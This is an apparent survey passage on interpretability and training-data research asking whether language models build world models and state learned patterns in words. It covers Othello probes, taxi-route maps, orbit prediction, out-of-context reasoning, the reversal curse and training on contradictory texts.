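Researchers use an intervention to test whether the network uses the board information that a probe finds in its activations. They alter the activations until the probe's output for a square changes from a white disc to a black one, then let the network finish its calculation. If the predicted moves now match the legal moves on the altered board, the network was using that information to choose them.

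### The board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on all the earlier color changes, but a list of moves includes only the squares where players placed their discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games in this form, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because another model trained without any of the games that began on one of the four possible opening squares still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

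The researchers could also read the board from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, misread only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. The researchers then edited the activations for 1,000 positions, changing one square of the represented board in each. They counted an error for each of the model's top choices that was illegal on the new board and each legal move missing from those choices. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the training data.

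A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, did badly in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was how the discs were labelled. A linear probe trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. This representation suits the model's task, since the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a model with a single layer.

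Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right. Changing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves, but it probably had a shortcut as well, because a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves late in the game. The loss rewards correct moves, so a model gains nothing from tracking more of the board than it needs to get them right.

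The idea of using games came from chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a model on chess moves and found that it predicted legal moves with high accuracy, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside it. Adam Karvonen looked for one in 2024, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) lists his study among those that found a representation of the world in a network.

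### Programs and their states

The text of a computer program is similar, because it lists instructions but leaves out most of what happens when the computer carries them out. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model on short programs for moving around a grid. For each program, the training text gave a few examples of the grid at the start and at the end, then the program itself, but it never showed the grid in between.

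As training went on, a probe could read these intermediate states from the model's activations more accurately. A probe might learn to interpret the programs itself, so Jin and Rinard also developed a control that separates what the model represents from what the probe has learned. They concluded that the model had begun to represent what the programs do, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

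Later work puts the hidden states into the training text. In 2025, Meta released the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. According to *CWM* (2025), its developers added a stage of training on records from a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and from software environments in which an AI agent acts and sees the result. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains what the interpreter records, called execution traces, look like. If a function takes x, sets y to x + 1 and returns y, the trace of a call with 3 records that x is 3 at the start, that y is 4 after the addition, and that the function returns 4.

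An execution trace is about as grounded as text can be, and it trains a model directly on a program's intermediate states. Jin and Rinard's model had to represent those states without ever seeing them, while Code World Model lowers its loss by predicting them correctly. Its developers report that it can simulate Python programs step by step, with early signs that this helps it reason about code. But a correct trace is evidence only about the model's output, and only a probe or an intervention could show what happens inside the model.

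### Places and dates

Othello moves and grid programs are a long way from ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in Llama 2, a family of general language models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the name of a place or a dated item through a base model and saved the activations on the last token of the name. Then they looked for a matrix of weights W that minimizes

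‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A holds the activations for all the names, and Y holds the true dates, or latitudes and longitudes. The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalizes large weights, to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in its training examples.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, cite the result as a case where projecting a model's internal vectors onto the right plane reveals a map of the world. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data to look for curved shapes as well as straight directions. It covers 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. It reports finding curved shapes for both time and space in the smallest Llama 2 model.

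These results show that a model trained on ordinary text can organize facts by place and date, but they don't show which text it learned this from. Llama 2 could have learned the location of the Lake of the Ozarks from a table of coordinates, or from travel writers who mention that it is in Missouri. Most writers are right about such things, so the model would have learned much the same map from either grounded or belief-dominated text.

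### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests for a world model are too easy. Its example is an imagined game in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is illegal only if the column is already full. A model that gives each column a probability of one-seventh, whatever is on the board, makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions.

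Their main experiment used routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southeast. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes computed with some noise in the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city. All three models' top predictions were legal turns almost 100% of the time, and the first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

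They then tested whether the models recognized when two routes had reached the same place. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. A perfect map scores 1 on this test, but the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

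In one test, the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66% when 1% of turns were replaced, and to 6% when 10% were replaced.

Beckmann and colleagues replied in September 2026 with a study of the random-walk model's internals. They found a representation for nearly every intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections a probe identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the representation of its current intersection with that of an intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in 8% of trials when they used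 a random intersection's representation instead.

On their account, the model's internal map is good, but the model sometimes represents the taxi's current position wrongly. The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a much smaller number of dimensions, so the intersections' representations overlap. When the taxi is still far from its destination on a long trip, which is very rare in the training data, the signal for its current position becomes weak. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The failures on the same-place test fit this account. The probe read the correct shared intersection from both routes in all 146 pairs that the researchers inspected, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test.

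When they strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the same-place score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of detour trips that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed. The other two models also did far worse on their measures, as the table shows.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-place score (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes with 10% hostile detours | Intersections that a probe can read reliably (Beckmann and colleagues) |
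|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Almost 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with noise | Almost 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The reply therefore overturns the original conclusion for only one of the three models. All three learned from accurate routes, but only the random walks led to a good map, perhaps because they include side streets that shortest routes leave out. Accurate text is not enough if it covers too little of the world it describes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on far fewer championship games failed them.

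The random-walk model also shows that a model can have the right information and still give the wrong answer, even when the training text contains no popular error. On trips where its route goes through a building, the model's map still contains the correct streets.

### The orbits of planets

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model learns Kepler's description or Newton's explanation from a record of positions.

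Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If the model had already learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

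The forces it predicted were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), in which the distance plays no part at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

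Liu and colleagues replied in February 2026 that the way the original model represented positions had handicapped it. Its developers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the untrained network had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the tokens' internal vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). Without accurate positions, the model could hardly have worked out distances, or the forces that depend on them.

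Liu and colleagues therefore trained models on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

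This makes sense if one writes out the prediction. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 · current − previous + (Δt)² · acceleration

The acceleration comes from the sun's gravity, so a model given only two positions needs something equivalent to the force, while a model given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it. But the formula also lets anyone with the two positions and the prediction recover the acceleration by subtraction, so a probe that finds the acceleration doesn't show that the model could apply Newton's law to a new problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes reveal only implicit knowledge and work only if researchers already know what to look for.

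The models that were given more positions, and so fitted ellipses, also predicted the orbits more accurately, so the loss gave no reason to prefer Newton's account. Training on positions rewards any rule that predicts them, and a deeper law helps only if the data include cases that the shallower rule gets wrong. A corpus that also covered tides, comets and falling objects might include such cases.

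### How much of a table does a model retain?

Othello and orbits follow rules that help a model with every prediction, but many real records contain facts that no rule can supply, such as a country's unemployment rate. A model can only memorize these facts, and memorizing one lowers the loss only where that fact appears.

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, tested how well models remember such figures. They asked 20 language models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions. If a is the model's answer and b the World Bank's figure, the error is

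|a − b| / max(a, b)

An answer twice as large as the true figure, or half as large, has an error of 0.5. Most models averaged around 0.4, and the best model averaged 0.19. The models did much better on some statistics, with average errors as low as 3.6% for population.

The errors also varied by country. They averaged 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. By income, they averaged 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. All 20 models showed a gap between regions. The measure itself may account for part of this, because a model that answers 100% for access to electricity will be nearly right about every rich country even if it has learned none of their figures. But the gap appeared for most of the statistics, so this can't be the whole explanation.

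The World Bank's tables give Chad as many rows as France. If the models had learned the figures mainly from those tables, we would expect them to be about equally accurate for both countries. Newspapers and websites presumably repeat the French figures far more often, so the pattern suggests that models retain numbers that recur in prose but lose most of those that appear only in a few tables. Moayeri and colleagues also suspect that the amount of training data plays a large role, but they didn't test this, and they found little correlation between the models' error for a country and its population or GDP. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tables remained in the training text after cleaning.

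The models had learned what a citation of the World Bank looks like. They named the World Bank in 650 answers, but the average error in these was 0.465, no better than in the rest. The format of a statistical report recurs thousands of times, so it is much easier to learn than the numbers in it. When one model could search the internet before answering, its error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups almost disappeared. These models are now three years old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current systems.

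### Does text alone give access to meaning?

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the link between words and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known illustration, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to the messages of the two people stranded there. It becomes so good at predicting replies that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so according to Bender and Koller it has no way to work out useful advice.

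The experiments in this section partly answer this objection. Li and colleagues cite the objection as one reason to think that language models may learn only surface statistics, but their interventions are strong evidence that a model trained on Othello moves learns more than that. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey, also treats the interventions as confirmation that the model's representation of the board causally affects its predictions. A network can therefore recover a hidden structure from form alone and use it, even for boards that could never occur in a game.

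Whether that structure refers to anything outside the model is harder to settle. The Othello model receives 60 arbitrary symbols. If the researchers had named them after 60 unrelated objects, training would have produced the same network, and nothing in it would refer to a board any more than to those objects. The probe can't settle the question, because the researchers supply its labels. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi model meets two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world, since its internal map has the same structure as the city and the model uses that structure to navigate. Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that the model knows what a street is.

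Grounded text also weakens the octopus comparison. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than form, and they discussed program code that comes with tests of what it should output. Jin and Rinard's programs came with examples of their expected output. An octopus that had also intercepted the islanders' building plans and measurements of which sticks broke under what load would be better placed to give advice about weapons. It would still have to connect those measurements to the question about the bear. The Othello model can't show whether a network would do that, because its vocabulary contains only board squares.

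## Can a model say in words what it has seen only as data?

Unlike the Othello model, a general language model can answer questions in English, so researchers can train it on new data and then ask it about that data. A correct answer is the first step of carry-over, because the model has stated in an ordinary sentence something it learned from grounded text.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes two kinds of out-of-context inference. The first is joining facts. For example, a model might be able to name the winner of the literature Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born without first writing down the year. The second is inferring a pattern, where a model can describe a regularity that runs through many training documents but isn't stated in any of them. Logs and tables mostly require the second kind.

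### An unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues ran the best-known test of this ability in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished chat model a little further on a small set of new text. The text gave only distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with code names. One document gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. No document stated that City 50337 was Paris.

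One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and distances from two more cities are normally enough to locate it. The researchers made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away, shifting each distance at random by up to 200 km, and rounding the result to the nearest 100 km. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each unknown city.

When asked which city a code stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time. It was also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in City 50337, with the four wrong options taken from neighboring countries. It gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. To prefer boeuf bourguignon to beef Wellington, it had to combine the location it had inferred with what it already knew about French food.

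A model might also say "Paris" because Paris is famous, so as a baseline the researchers measured how often the model gave each city's name when asked about the other codes. A model that always answered "Paris" would have scored no better than this baseline.

The city's fame did affect the results, though. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models answered Istanbul, even when the training text included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attributed this to a strong bias from pretraining and chose five large, famous cities for the main experiment. The 56% therefore applies to cases in which that bias did not favor a wrong answer. Ankara is the more relevant case for carry-over, and the models got it wrong even though nobody had written that City 50337 was Istanbul. A real corpus may also contain prose that directly contradicts the data.

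### Coins, functions and hidden bits

The study had five tasks, all with the same design. The table shows how GPT-3.5 did on each.

| Task | A training example | The hidden fact | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Coin KLS landed heads | KLS lands heads 70% of the time | Beat the baseline on the direction of the bias, but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one |
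| Functions | A function with a random name turns 19 into 6 | It divides by 3 and rounds down | Defined most of the simple functions, but failed on some |
| Mixture of functions | 76 becomes 75, 45 becomes 44, −19 becomes −20 | Every example uses either x − 1 or 3x | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | The sum of four to six hidden bits is odd | Which bits are 1 and which are 0 | Gave the right value a probability of 80% |

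The coins are the closest match to the ward's log, because in both, single rows are noisy and the pattern appears only in the total. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% accuracy, takes at least 122 flips. In 122 flips, the first coin lands heads about 85 times and the second about 98 times, give or take five.

When the researchers asked whether a biased coin landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100, every model gave 80 a higher probability than 70, including those trained on the 70% coin. But the gap was larger for models trained on the 80% coin. The researchers could tell from the size of the gap alone which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So information from more than a hundred documents had slightly shifted the probabilities of the answers, without changing which answer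 was most probable.

The models also exaggerated the bias. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, they gave heads a probability above 90%, although a prediction of 80% would minimize the next-token loss. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why. They suspect either the earlier training that turned these models into assistants or some undisclosed detail of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Results on the functions were erratic. GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. In a separate run it did well with large constants such as x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often as a function in its pretraining data.

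In the mixture task, the hidden functions had no name. The model learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly but did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five. This gap between predicting and describing matters for ordinary records, where patterns rarely have names.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models (to save money, the researchers did not train GPT-4 on the functions task). On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data, so its gain came from using the hidden fact better. Larger models did not always do better, since on the parity task the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was better than the one with 70 billion at stating a bit's value, though worse at some other uses of it.

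The researchers also gave an unmodified GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, without letting it reason in writing. On every task, it did worse on average than the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models therefore probably inferred the pattern during training, rather than recalling a few examples and working it out when asked.

### How the set-up helped

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on clean data, which is very different from pretraining on a mixed corpus. Each model saw only one kind of document, and every document was relevant to one of the hidden facts. In four of the five tasks, the name of the hidden thing appeared in both the training text and the question. In the city task, standing instructions also told the model that a GPS company gives real cities coded names. A pretraining corpus contains no such hint, and billions of irrelevant pages surround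 the useful rows.

The researchers acknowledge most of this, but add that the variety of a real corpus might also help. In 2024 they thought models were unlikely to manage more complex inferences of this kind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current systems.

### Linking a code name to a known idea

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, suggests why the experiment worked. It repeats several of the tasks on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, using a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the network's own weights unchanged.

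The add-on pushed the activations in almost the same direction whatever the text. The researchers then replaced it with a trained steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations wherever the code name appeared. With this vector alone, the model could still answer questions about the hidden city or function.

Their tentative explanation is that the base model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses for all kinds of questions about Tokyo. Fine-tuning only has to link "City 12345" to that representation, and the model can then apply what it already knows about Japanese food. The vectors that training found complicate this account, because they looked very different from the obvious candidate, the activations for the real city minus those for its code name.

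If the explanation is right, a model can most easily describe a pattern in words when it already has a concept for it. This limitation matters little for popular errors. Believers and skeptics have both written about whether births rise at full moon, so a model already represents both claims, and the data would only have to strengthen the right one.

Whether the model could put a pattern into words also depended on how it was trained. When Wang and colleagues put add-ons in every layer of the network, the model could almost never describe the functions or identify the cities. With an add-on in a single well-chosen layer, it could describe the functions and, to a lesser extent, identify the cities.

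A model fine-tuned to choose risky options may also describe itself as risk-loving, even if the training data never labels those options as risky. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a single steering vector captures most of this effect too. But each behavior had its own representation, so these models had not acquired a general ability to report what they had learned.

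A model may also infer something other than what the data are about. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier result in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved in general as if it were living in the 19th century, so it had drawn a conclusion about the writers rather than about birds. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five models that correct and false inferences from new facts share one mechanism, in which the model associates concepts that occur together, and that whether the inference is correct depends on whether those concepts are causally related.

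### Facts that work in only one direction

A model may fail to answer with a fact it has stored, for several reasons. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test. GPT-4 made up celebrities and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts. In one group of facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another the description came first. The fine-tuned models could not complete the facts in the opposite order.

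In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2023 talk, Evans gave the example of a model trained on the single fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Such a model cannot identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but any leading model can if the same sentence is in the prompt. The model can therefore make the inference, but it can't recall the fact from training when given only the mother's name.

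This follows from how the next-token loss works. On the sentence about Tom Cruise, the loss penalizes the model for failing to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but it doesn't train the model to predict "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things are mentioned very often and most things rarely, so many facts appear in only one order. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models did much better on reversed questions.

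Treutlein and colleagues' models largely avoided the reversal curse. They could work out which input had produced a given output, and pick out the code name of the city in France. The researchers suggest this is because a simple function is a rule, and pretraining had already taught the models to reverse rules. The link between a made-up celebrity and a film is arbitrary, so a model has no rule for working back from the film to the name.

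### Joining two facts without writing anything down

A fact from a table is often useful only when combined with another. The ward's log gives dates but not phases of the moon, so a model has to combine it with an almanac to test the folk belief.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models recalled each fact perfectly. They usually answered these questions correctly if they could reason in writing first, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

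Balesni and colleagues found two exceptions to this failure. The models could combine two new facts if both had appeared in the same training document, and they could combine a new fact with one they had learned in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues' models did something similar to the second when they answered the food question by combining a newly inferred location with what they already knew about national dishes.

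A model can answer a question about real facts correctly without working out the answer from those facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" because it has often seen that country mentioned alongside her. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

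Later models do better. For Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Answering immediately, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. These models are no longer the newest. Assistants that reason in writing can also avoid the problem if they can recall each fact separately and think to look for it.

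### Stored but out of reach

A model can also have a fact in its weights without being able to use it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the others. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording memorized the biographies but generally could not answer the questions, while models that had seen the same facts in several wordings could.

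A model can predict a fact correctly in its training text and still fail to answer a question about it, because the loss only requires the right word in the right place. Suppose the only text about a woman gives her birthplace, then her university, then her employer. A model can predict the employer from the whole preceding passage as well as from her name, but a question about her employer supplies only the name. If other texts word these facts differently, the passage before the employer changes and only her name stays the same.

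Treutlein and colleagues generated many paraphrases of each document with this work in mind. They might have seen much less transfer if they had stated every distance in the same wording. Tables and logs repeat one format throughout.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models often get rare facts wrong. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from a rule. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a corpus, and large models seldom get it wrong. Other people's birthdays may appear only once, for instance in an obituary.

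The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of observations that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences giving someone's birthday, 800 about celebrities who appear many times and 200 about people who appear only once. About 20% of further birthday sentences would then be about people missing from the corpus. A model that always names a date has to guess for these people and will nearly always be wrong, so its error rate on further birthday sentences will be at least about 20%.

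The errors in this calculation concern people the model has never read about, and the facts seen once are used to estimate how many such people there are. The bound could therefore still apply to a model that remembered every obituary. A model can avoid the errors by declining to answer, but the loss does little to encourage this in a base model if people who write about birthdays hardly ever say that they don't know the date.

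Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, made an earlier version of the argument. It applies to models that are calibrated, as the base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study mostly were. If half of all posts of some kind state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model that writes such posts will make up about half of them. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship and reduced false statements by making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that the argument no longer sets a minimum rate of false statements once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

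### One row or thousands

In the version of the ward's log where births really do rise from 20 to 24 at full moon, nearly every barrier applies to a single row, such as 17 births on 3 May. No rule predicts the exact number, so the model has to memorize it from one appearance in one format. The row gives the date before the count, so a question that starts from the count is harder to answer. Even a model that remembers the row must connect it to the phase of the moon before the row can tell it anything about the full-moon pattern. A model will probably be able to state such a number in prose only if people quote it in several ways, as they do with the population of France.

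The model is more likely to be able to put the rise at full moon into words. Pretraining rewards the model for learning it on every full-moon row, other wards' logs show it in other formats, and because it is a rule, it is less exposed to the reversal curse. There is also enough data in principle, since the same kind of calculation as for the coins shows that nine full moons are enough to tell an average of 24 from an average of 20 correctly nine times in ten.

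But the reward is small. Learning about the rise lowers a model's loss by 0.018 bits per row of the log, whereas learning that a coin lands heads 70% of the time lowers it by 0.12 bits per flip. Treutlein and colleagues used 1,500 flips per coin. A ward would have to keep its log for about 27 years to match the total reduction from those flips. Even after four passes through the flips, GPT-3.5 could not state in words whether a coin was biased.

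The log also contains no name that a question could refer to. "Are more babies born at full moon?" shares hardly a word with rows of dates and figures, so the log is more like the mixture task, where the model predicted almost perfectly but described poorly. A paper that prints such a table and then states the pattern in a sentence connects the figures to the words a question would use. If a model does describe a regularity from raw records in prose, documents of this kind have probably helped, even if they were about other wards or other subjects.

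## When training texts contradict each other, which one does the model come to believe?

A paper that prints a ward's figures and describes the pattern in words may help a model state the fact in words. But the same corpus may contain a hundred forum posts that state the opposite. A model can predict each text in its own context, but that doesn't determine what it will answer when a question gives no hint about who is speaking. Researchers study this by writing the contradictory texts themselves, so they know how many there are of each kind and how they differ.

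"Believe" is shorthand here. Most of these experiments measure only which answer the model assigns a higher probability after training, but one also checks whether the model uses a claim in other tasks and defends it in an argument.

### Random slips and shared rules

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appear twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In one version every wrong solution contains a random error, while in the other the errors are coherent, with all wrong solutions to a given type of problem following the same false rule. Right and wrong solutions are equally common and have the same format, so neither frequency nor style favors the correct solutions.

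To score a model, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that his error-generating program could have written for a problem, and computes

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over the whole list)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and a model of the same size scored 59.4% on a second corpus. Against the shared false rules, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8% and the smaller ones scored between 43.5% and 46.4%. These scores fall below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3%, which is no preference.

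The obvious explanation is that a model can learn either the correct method or a false rule once and apply it to every problem, but can't predict random errors from the problem. Krestnikov designed the study around a version of this idea, in which training favors whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Two experiments he designed to confirm that version did not confirm it.

### Why Krestnikov withdrew the larger effect

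The preference looked much stronger in the first version of the study, which compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. The 86-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4% of pairs.

The problem is that random errors spread probability over many wrong solutions. An average problem has 12 possible wrong solutions. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% and splits the other 50% evenly among the 12. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one comes out ahead in every comparison with a wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

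Krestnikov had relied on an experiment in which the wrong solutions followed either one false rule or a random choice between two. In paired comparisons, the correct solution beat the wrong one 47% of the time with one rule and 79% with two. He had taken this as a sign that less predictable errors are harder for a model to fit. When he summed the probabilities of all the wrong solutions, however, the correct share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, because the second rule had only split the same probability of error between two wrong solutions.

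In the other experiment, he made a single false rule more complex by increasing the constants it stored from 1 to 64. The correct share did not rise. He therefore withdrew the claim that models favor the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe. He also withdrew the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that models score below chance against coherent errors.

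The way errors split among different answers is little evidence of a preference in the model, but it still affects what the model writes. Suppose one text in five is correct, and the errors in the rest are spread evenly over 12 answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 20% and each error about 7%. Always choosing the most probable answer would then produce the truth every time, but if the incorrect texts all shared one error, it would produce that error every time.

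When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the shared rules. He notes that splitting could also explain this gap.

He also varied the proportions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct share was 36.1%, well above the 20% that frequency alone would give. The model showed no such preference for correct solutions when the errors followed a shared false rule. It ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

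### One exception, and an error that does better

| How the wrong solutions arise | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| One false rule for each type of problem | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| A fixed amount added to the first multiplication | 55.6% | Not run |
| An amount added that depends on one digit | Not run | 43.4% |

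The two columns come from different tests, since the larger models faced problems that they had not seen in training.

Krestnikov reports one exception, shown in the third row. Adding the same amount to the first multiplication of every problem is a coherent error with only one wrong answer, yet the correct solution came out ahead at every model size, with 62.6% in the smallest. He has no tested explanation, but points out that this rule leaves the rest of the solution correct. The correct arithmetic in the later steps may count against the rule, which would be a small case of related knowledge making a model less likely to learn a falsehood that its training texts share.

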